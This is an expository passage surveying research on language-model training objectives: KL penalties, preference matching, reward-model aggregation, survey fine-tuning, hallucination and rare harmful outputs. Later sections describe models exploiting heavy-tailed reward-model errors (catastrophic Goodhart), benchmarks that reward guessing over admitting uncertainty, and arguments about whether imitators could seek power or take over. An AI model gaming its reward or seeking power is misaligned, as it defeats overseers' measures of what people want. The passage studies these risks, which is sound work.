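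The other two rows show a bias from the reference model. At β = 1, the target mostly repeats whatever answer the reference model favored, even if that answer is less popular. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Tuning β does not fix this in general. If the reference model gives the majority's answer a 10% probability, a β of about 0.018 happens to produce 51%, but if it gives that answer 90%, every β produces more than 90%. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the reverse-KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the bias.

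Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect that length partly explains this, since longer texts are generally less probable. As with synonyms, a low probability for one wording doesn't prove that the model gives little probability to the opinion it expresses.

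### Matching preferences with an entropy term

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with the model's own entropy:

Σ q(x) [r(x) − log q(x)].

Suppose there are only two answers and the model gives the first one a share q. Raising q slightly changes the objective at the rate

r₁ − r₂ − ln(q/(1 − q)).

The first part is the gain in reward and the last is the effect on entropy. They balance when ln(q/(1 − q)) equals the reward gap, so a gap of ln(51/49) gives q = 51%.

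The same holds for any number of answers, because the objective equals log Z − KL(q‖e^r/Z), where Z makes the target's probabilities add up to one. Preference matching still minimizes a reverse KL, but to a target without the reference model. The usual method would have the same target if β were 1 and the reference model gave every text the same probability. Xiao and colleagues prove that the entropy term is the only penalty that leads to this target, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum. Its weight has to be exactly 1, since a smaller weight would exaggerate the majority again.

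In practice, the method produced bad text at first. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and without a reference model, only the reward model keeps the trained model away from them. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard training. One answer from Llama-2-7B was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

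Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keep the usual penalty for the rest. How often people give an answer then helps determine whether it counts as sensible, but no longer affects the proportions among sensible answers.

The measure of success was the KL divergence from the trained model's preferences between two answers to the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%), but a large mismatch remained. If the reward model were evenly split on every pair and the language model always put all its probability on one answer, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69. Llama-2-7B was still at more than twice that value. The matched models also had lower entropy than the standard ones (0.79 against 1.05 for Llama-2-7B), so they were closer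 to the reward model without being more varied overall. The test compares the language model only with a reward model, so it can't show whether either represents people.

### What the reward model does with disagreement

The reward gap accurately reflects the size of the minority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if a developer pools comparisons from people who disagree and fits one score per answer, the scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking answers by the average share of comparisons they win. The proof assumes people compare every pair equally often.

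Suppose a chatbot is asked about a disputed policy and can argue for it (A), present both sides (B) or argue against it (C). Sixty percent of the judges rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B, both sides | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
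| C, against | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the target gives B about 95% of the probability, so the majority's first choice nearly disappears. If the judges had never seen C, A would have won 60–40.

Preference matching would not restore the right proportions in this case, because it matches the preferences implied by the fitted scores, which already misrepresent the judges. It gives A 38%, B 51% and C 11%, although 60% of the judges put A first, 40% put B first and nobody put C first.

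Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. An organized group of annotators could use this to shift a model's answers.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Omitting it is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

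Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers welfare by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%, the poorer students. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. The comparisons would be identical if the poorer students gained 2,000 units instead. A model trained on these comparisons can therefore fall short of the best average welfare by any amount. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, whether or not it uses the Bradley-Terry model, can always rank answers by average welfare from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

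Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted scores generally rank answers correctly if individual departures from the average are random, independent and similarly distributed for every answer. Differences in taste about jokes might roughly meet this condition, but Pell Grant information doesn't because its value varies far more between people than the value of most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extra weight to strong feelings could mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

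A developer can at least detect that annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers. They used a public dataset in which annotators had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation after training on the helpfulness half and 77% after training on the harmlessness half. Training on both halves lowered the figure to 53%, even though the model received no information that the data contained two standards.

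### One reward model for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward fits a particular group. The distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the features the reward uses. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the highest guaranteed error. The paper calls its results an impossibility theorem, though part of the conclusion is unsurprising, because one ranking can't agree with two people who rank the same answers in opposite orders.

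Their first experiment is more informative because the two groups' wishes were compatible. Simulated annotators compared continuations of movie reviews; 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones, and a review can easily be both. After standard training with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, even though the majority had no reason to oppose shorter ones.

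In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the groups' relative sizes and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

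When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences was below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually scored the minority's preferred answer lower. Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2 to 1, when the minority was a third of the users. This fits how pooling works, because when the groups disagree about a pair, the larger one determines which answer scores higher, whether it makes up two-thirds of the annotators or ten-elevenths.

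Their remedy fits several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits each one to its assigned annotators, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. For the two groups in the table, the resulting model beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on the 10-to-1 data won 55% and 45%.

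GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts. The experiment also had exactly two groups with consistent preferences, so real disagreement would be harder to sort out. The remedy isn't designed to represent groups in proportion to their size, so a group with 5% of the annotators can get as much attention as one with 95%.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

The studies so far used reward models and simulated annotators. Opinion surveys allow a more direct test because they record what share of a real population gives each answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models with survey respondents. According to Xiao and colleagues, the study found that models skew strongly toward dominant views, often giving the most common opinion more than 99% of the probability.

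Newer models have similar problems. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, tested 15 models against seven social surveys, four of which followed the same people over time. They compared both the distribution of single answers and the relationships between answers, such as how well a person's other characteristics predict an outcome. When the prompts gave little information about each person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types.

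A model can match the average human answer and still make this kind of error. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of such comparisons, describes a 2024 study in which the average answers were fairly close to the human ones, but 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how answers vary with characteristics such as age or party, differed significantly from those in the human data. In another study covered by the review, even the share of respondents giving a particular answer differed from the human share by about 12 percentage points on average across nearly 300 questions.

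More detailed prompts don't fully solve the problem either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' answers to workplace questionnaires with the employees' own. The score covered both the distribution of answers and the relationships between them. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other employees and 0.89 for the same people's real answers.

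### Fine-tuning on survey answers

These tests mostly asked models to imitate a population without first training them on its answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, added that training. They measure diversity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(x)².

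An even choice among k answers has a collision probability of 1/k. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. It is 1 if the model is as diverse as people, above 1 if less diverse, and below 1 if more diverse.

In the five-point survey at the start, where nearly everyone was strongly for or strongly against, two people agree with probability 0.41. Two answers from the one-sided model agree with probability 0.82, so R is 2. For the even model the probability is 0.20, so R is about 0.5. But R doesn't measure which opinions a model expresses. A model that put 45% on "somewhat against" and 45% on "somewhat for" could have a perfect R of 1 while getting almost everyone's position wrong.

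Skobelev and colleagues prove that the diversity error can't exceed the square root of the forward KL from people to the model:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The proof treats a collision as an event in a draw of two answers. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the human pairs and the model's pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. Because the answers in each pair are independent, that divergence is twice the divergence between single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

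A forward KL of 0.01 therefore limits the error to 0.1. The bound is loose when the fit is poor. For the even model in the five-point survey, the forward KL is 0.56 and the bound is 0.75, but the actual error is 0.21. The bound is also of little use for long texts, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a hundred-token answer reaches 1 nat, where the bound no longer rules out any error.

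The same proof works with reverse KL, because total variation is the same in both directions. The bound is useful only when training aims to match the distribution of human answers, which reward training normally doesn't. Skobelev and colleagues add that more data can bring a preference-trained model closer to its own target under suitable conditions, but this may not close any gap between that target and people.

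Likelihood training on limited data can also misrepresent how diverse people's answers are. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and each of many models learns from one respondent. Each model then always repeats its respondent's answer, even though the models are evenly split as a group. Random variation between training samples makes each model's answers less diverse than people's. A model's initial tendencies can instead make its answers too diverse, for example if it starts by spreading its probability too widely. Skobelev and colleagues trained 20,000 small networks on two artificial languages and found errors in both directions.

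For the main experiment, they fine-tuned four chat models on answers to the General Social Survey of US adults, the American National Election Studies and part of the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. They compared each model's probabilities with the group's actual answers for more than 34,000 combinations of question and group. The table gives the median R before training and after training on the largest sample.

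| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |

Three of the four models began with far too little diversity, but all four ended close to the human level. With early stopping, which ends training before a model overfits, about 3,000 examples were enough to keep every median within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from that level. The smaller Qwen model started with nearly the right diversity on the General Social Survey, but its R rose to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

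The models also learned which opinions people held. Training reduced the median total variation distance between a model's answers and the group's from between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey, to between 0.06 and 0.11, which means that 6% to 11% of the probability was still on the wrong answers. On respondents whose answers were not used for training or for choosing when to stop, the median R was between 1.03 and 1.08. The distances for these respondents were larger, at 0.19 to 0.28, partly because some groups had as few as five of them, too few to estimate the group's opinion precisely.

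Skobelev and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer programs. They measured structural similarity because two solutions to a problem are rarely identical. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than those of human programmers, while the two Qwen models' programs were less alike. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level.

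The survey results support the claim that likelihood training recovers the proportions of opinion in a population when it has enough of that population's answers. They also make it more likely that uniform examples, rather than the objective, caused Olmo 3's losses in supervised fine-tuning.

The experiment tests one question at a time, with the answers listed in the prompt. A model could match the proportions on every question and still combine opinions in ways that real people rarely do, just as Minka's approximation was correct for each variable separately but wrong about their agreement. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model would produce the same range of views in an essay or in advice.

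Matching a population's opinions also requires choosing the population. The General Social Survey data run from 1972 to 2024, and Skobelev and colleagues count every respondent equally. On questions where American opinion has changed a lot, a model that fits the pooled answers perfectly may reproduce a split that doesn't match any single year's answers, unless the prompt includes the year.

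## What does each objective do with rare and harmful behavior?

A model that matched a population exactly would also match what its members do very rarely. Some of this rare behavior is cruel or false, and some is valuable, such as an unusual proof. In the textbook account, which Aboulalaâ also gives, likelihood training must leave some probability on all of it, because the forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything people do. A model that minimizes the reverse KL can drop the cruel replies, but it can also drop the unusual proof.

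The account correctly describes what happens in the limit, but it is a poor guide to how closely either objective controls behavior that is merely very rare.

### The cost of a one-in-a-million behavior

Suppose that one human reply in a million shows some behavior, and that a model gives this behavior only a millionth of that probability, or 10^-12. The behavior then adds

10^-6 × ln(10^-6/10^-12) ≈ 0.000014 nats

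to the forward KL. If replies average 200 tokens, that is less than 0.0000001 nats per token. The two students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* differed by 0.28. For this behavior to add even one nat, the model would have to give it a probability of about 10^-434,300. The penalty has no upper limit, but a model can all but eliminate a rare behavior at almost no cost.

In the opposite case, where the model shows a behavior once in a million replies and people show it once in 10^12, the reverse KL rises by the same amount, 0.000014 nats. A score of −1 on a one-in-a-million output lowers the expected reward by only 0.000001.

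The gradients still show some of the textbook contrast. By the formulas given earlier for a model that can match its target, the forward KL pushes the neglected behavior up about 70,000 times harder than the reverse KL does. When the model overproduces the behavior, the reverse KL pushes it down about 14 times harder. But all of these pushes are tiny, and a training algorithm has to estimate them from samples. If reward training samples 100,000 answers, a one-in-a-million behavior has a 90% chance of never appearing. The model may still learn to avoid the behavior from related examples, because the same parameters serve many contexts, but whether it does barely affects the objective.

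At a billion replies a day, a behavior with a probability of one in a million appears about a thousand times a day, while one with a probability of one in a trillion appears about once in three years. Two models can differ this much in how often they behave harmfully and still have practically the same loss.

Even perfect reward training would not remove the behavior entirely unless the reward for it were infinitely negative. If the behavior scores one point lower than everything else and β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies its probability by e^-10, which reduces a thousand cases a day to one every three weeks. At β = 1, about 370 cases a day remain.

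Developers often exclude some of the least likely tokens when the model generates text. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens have 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token text will then almost certainly contain one, and everything after it may go wrong. A common remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. This removes unlikely tokens whatever objective trained the model, but a behavior can be rare without containing any. Twenty choices in a row with a probability of one half each produce a one-in-a-million reply, and nucleus sampling would normally keep all twenty.

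### False statements that nobody wrote

Models repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, but they also state falsehoods that appear nowhere in it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that good predictors of text will make such errors even if their training text contains none. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose 20% of birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about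 20% of birthday statements in new human text will be about birthdays missing from the training text.

A calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must give such unseen statements about 20% of its own birthday statements. It has no way to tell which date is right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% is false. In general,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − smaller terms.

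The smaller terms matter least when the plausible falsehoods far outnumber the truths. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under weaker assumptions one of these terms grows with the size of the training text, so the bound eventually no longer rules anything out.

Calibration follows from minimizing the forward KL. Kalai and colleagues consider all statements that a model gives more than a certain probability. If the total probability of these statements were too high or too low, multiplying each one's probability by the same factor would reduce the loss, so a model at the minimum has no such error. A model can avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating only sentences from its training text, but it then leaves out most of what people write. Kalai and colleagues also cite two theoretical studies showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond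 its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

The bound does not cover errors about facts that the text mentions repeatedly, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for these errors, so the errors must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

Simulations by Miao and Kearns support the theory. The novelty of the training set affected false statements as predicted, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same work, giving selected training examples extra weight made the model less calibrated and cut false statements by up to 40%. The facts were synthetic, and the models were far simpler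 than a modern language model.

Real models also make more errors about rare subjects. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) grouped questions by the popularity of their subject and found two to three times as many false answers in the worst quarter as in the best. For one Llama model with eight billion parameters, the rates were 89% and 32%. Training models to decline to answer when their confidence was low reduced false answers, but 36% of all questions still received a wrong answer that was too confident for the method to catch.

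Reward training can reduce these errors by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model optimized for such tests should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer that is right with probability c then scores 10c − 9 on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.9. Reverse KL allows a model to drop falsehoods, but this is useful only if the score penalizes them.

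### Estimating behavior that tests miss

Invented birthdays are common enough to count in a test, but much harmful behavior is too rare. If none of a thousand test replies is harmful, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or three million harmful replies in a billion.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, first when the model always chose the most probable token and then across 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

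| | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge classified the replies, so some of the increase may be error. If every reply were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. But the result for Olmo 3 implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. If it was as accurate on the other models, most of their increase is real. Context can also make a rare behavior likely. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

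Developers can try to predict rare behavior from a small sample of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test request is to produce the behavior, even if it has not yet done so. They then extrapolate from the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes it will shrink by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in requests. On that assumption, the exponent will be about 2.5 at a million requests, and the worst request will produce the behavior about once in 340 tries.

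The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining misses could be large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

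Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, although attackers adapt. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of about a thousand, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would take a factor of a million. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of real use also loses precision as events become rarer.

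### When rare outputs earn enormous scores

A rare output has little effect on the expected reward if its score is moderate, but rare outputs can dominate it if the reward model makes large enough errors in scoring them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned score, or proxy reward, as the true value of an answer plus an error, and examines whether the KL penalty keeps a model from exploiting the error.

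The answer depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any M and any ε > 0 there is a model whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε.

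The proof constructs such a model. To raise the average score by about c, it moves a share c/t of the probability onto answers that score above t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) ln[(c/t)/P(score > t)].

Raising t makes these answers rarer in the reference model, which increases the logarithm, but the new model can also produce them less often for the same gain in average score. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence from the reference model approaches zero. The table shows the divergence required to raise the average score by at least 10, for a heavy tail where P(score > t) = 1/t³ and a light tail where it is e^−t.

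| t | Share of answers above t in the new model | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the new model differs from the reference model in only one answer in 100,000. If the high scores come from scoring errors, users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the KL divergence goes to zero, even if the proxy reward grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

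Increasing β does not help if the reward is heavy-tailed, because the sum Z in the formula for the target distribution is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum. A finite set of texts cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but very large errors can produce nearly the same effect.

With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true value of the optimal model without limit. This result can fail if the error depends on true value. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores gives no gain in true value. Kwa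 and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains earlier experiments in which too much reward training made models worse.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens were light-tailed for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors. The theorem shows only that harmful solutions exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a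 fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence than find the solutions with almost no KL divergence.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. They note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavier tails by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of answers. With the usual KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

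They got steadier results with a Rényi penalty, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more than KL does. In the last row of the table, the heavy-tailed solution has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2, ln Σ q(x)²/π_ref(x), is about 18. With the Rényi penalty, the stronger reward model's score typically rose and then leveled off. The tails were artificial and no people judged the answers, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs in practice.

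An automatic checker that scores each answer 0 or 1 rules out this failure. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can change the average score by at most about 0.012. A faulty checker can still reward wrong answers, but a model has to give them often to gain much.

### Rare answers worth keeping

Correct solutions that a model seldom produces can disappear because training rarely samples them, which is also why harmful replies survive. *F-GRPO* (2026) studies the usual setting, in which the algorithm draws a group of answers to each problem and rewards only the correctness of the result. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method half the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time. A group of 16 answers will almost always include the standard solution, but 85% of groups will not include the unusual one. In those groups, training reinforces only the standard method.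 This sampling effect adds to the drift toward common answers that Sinha and colleagues described.

Likelihood training gives rare solutions more protection in principle, but the protection is weak for the rarest. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million tries, and a checker can recognize the solution. A million tries then have a 63% chance of finding it. If further training lowers the chance of success per try to 10^-12, a million tries will almost certainly fail, although the forward KL from the old model to the new one is only about 0.000013 nats.

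Such a solution is useful only if someone recognizes it among the failures, whereas a harmful reply can do damage the first time a user reads it. So a wide tail helps most when a reliable checker examines every answer, and is most dangerous when answers go straight to users.

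## Should a model stay close to human data or maximize what people approve?

Without a reliable checker to filter a model's answers before users see them, a developer needs another way to prevent bad ones. One way is to keep the model close to human text, since people rarely write the worst things a model could write. Another is to make the score a better measure of what people approve of, and then maximize it.

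### Is closeness to web text a hack?

Korbak and colleagues posted a version of their Bayesian argument on a forum for AI safety research. A commenter objected to the role it gives human text, writing that keeping a model near its starting point "feels like more of a hack to me." The commenter would rather improve the measure of what people want and then maximize it.

The objection is sound if the score is right, because no mixture of answers can then score higher than the best one. If users want variety, the developer can include it in the score, for instance by asking judges to rate a list of five jokes instead of one. The best list will contain five different jokes. This is harder when the variety has to be across many users. No judge reads all the birthday poems a chatbot writes in a day, so none lowers its score for sending everyone the same poem.

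Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so developers could train a model on it first and then adjust what the model learned. The second step should be easier than learning good behavior from scratch, because the reward model has to be right only about texts that resemble web text. Korbak also argued that a perfect reward model may be unrealistic and that a good Bayesian would not trust one blindly. In Xiao and colleagues' first attempt at training without a reference model, one model ended up repeating the word "thank", which supports the practical case for staying close to web text. The suggestion that web text carries human values is weaker, because people write things for many reasons besides valuing them.

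Staying close to human text protects against errors in the reward model mainly when the overrated answer is one that people would rarely write. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer one point above a good one. By the equation for the target distribution, at β = 0.1 this error multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by e^10, or about 22,000. If the bad answer is gibberish that the reference model produces a billion times less often than the good answer, it will still be about 45,000 times rarer after training. But if it is a flattering answer that starts out only ten times rarer, it will end up about 2,200 times as common as the good one.

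Korbak attributed the disagreement to a philosophical difference. Some people want a language model to be a decision-maker that acts in the world, and others want it to model a probability distribution over texts. Training a decision-maker, such as one that sends queries to a search engine, may produce a single best action in each situation, and Korbak accepted that this is arguably what one wants. Human text would then be useful only as a means of learning those actions. For a conversational system that serves as a store of knowledge and common sense, staying close to what people know and how they reason may be valuable in itself.

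The two sides disagreed less about practice. The commenter expected that, as long as training changes models only a little, any reasonable method that raises the reward and limits the change could be made to work. Korbak found this plausible and replied that most such methods, including stopping training early, amount to an implicit KL penalty.

### A robot that imitates by failing

Staying close to human behavior can also go wrong when the learner cannot do what people do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in *Against mimicry*, an essay about "copycats", AI systems that predict what their user would do and then do it. He sees a real advantage in copycats, because one won't plan to take over the world unless its user would, which is a simple reason to trust it. He also doesn't think limited human skill is a serious obstacle, because a person working with the help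 of one AI system can produce examples for training the next.

Christiano's example of what goes wrong is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. He points out that, by many natural measures, the robot best imitates the person by failing every time.

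The reverse KL from the robot to the person is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, if the robot always fails. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the reverse KL is infinite, because the person never does that. The forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks quickly. To compare the options, suppose that anything an agent never does still gets a probability of one in a million. The divergences in nats are then:

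| What the robot does | Forward KL, comparing movements | Reverse KL, comparing movements | Forward KL, comparing results | Reverse KL, comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 12.93 | 3.00 | 12.93 | 3.00 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 13.08 | 13.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stacks slowly | 13.62 | 13.82 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

In this example, what counts as the same act matters much more than the direction of the KL. Both directions favor constant failure when we compare movements, though the forward KL does so by only 0.15 nats. If we compare only whether the blocks end up stacked, both favor stacking.

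Christiano adds that the robot would be hardest to tell apart from the person if it always failed, but this depends on the test. A judge who watches one trial and guesses who performed it can be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails only as often as the person does.

People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that maximization is a sensible response and the only one researchers really understand. A developer could maximize either a reward for outcomes, inferred from the person's behavior, or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions carry out the person's intent. Christiano still thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation, because maximization has its own problems.

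*Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post about using fast copies of human imitators to prevent the creation of dangerous AI, led to a discussion of this example. The post's author argued that a good predictor will learn whatever human behavior it is able to learn, and that wanting the robot to find its own way of doing the task is just wishing for a safe AI that goes beyond imitation. The first point doesn't help the robot, which cannot learn to stack quickly. The second is fair, since a robot free to stack the blocks by any method could use one its teacher would have forbidden.

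A small language model might get a calculation right only if it writes out twenty steps where people write two. Likelihood training on human solutions would discourage the extra steps, while training that rewards only a correct final answer would encourage them.

### Would a good imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people probably wouldn't take control and let everyone die. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator is likely to be a good one. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster needs to explain carefully how training an AI to imitate people could produce behavior so unlike theirs.

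Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model trained to imitate people's decisions will probably learn to plan, because those decisions come partly from planning. But the model is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. For example, a person might plan only a few weeks ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a model might pursue its goal by gathering power, even though no person in the data did. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters and allowed that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

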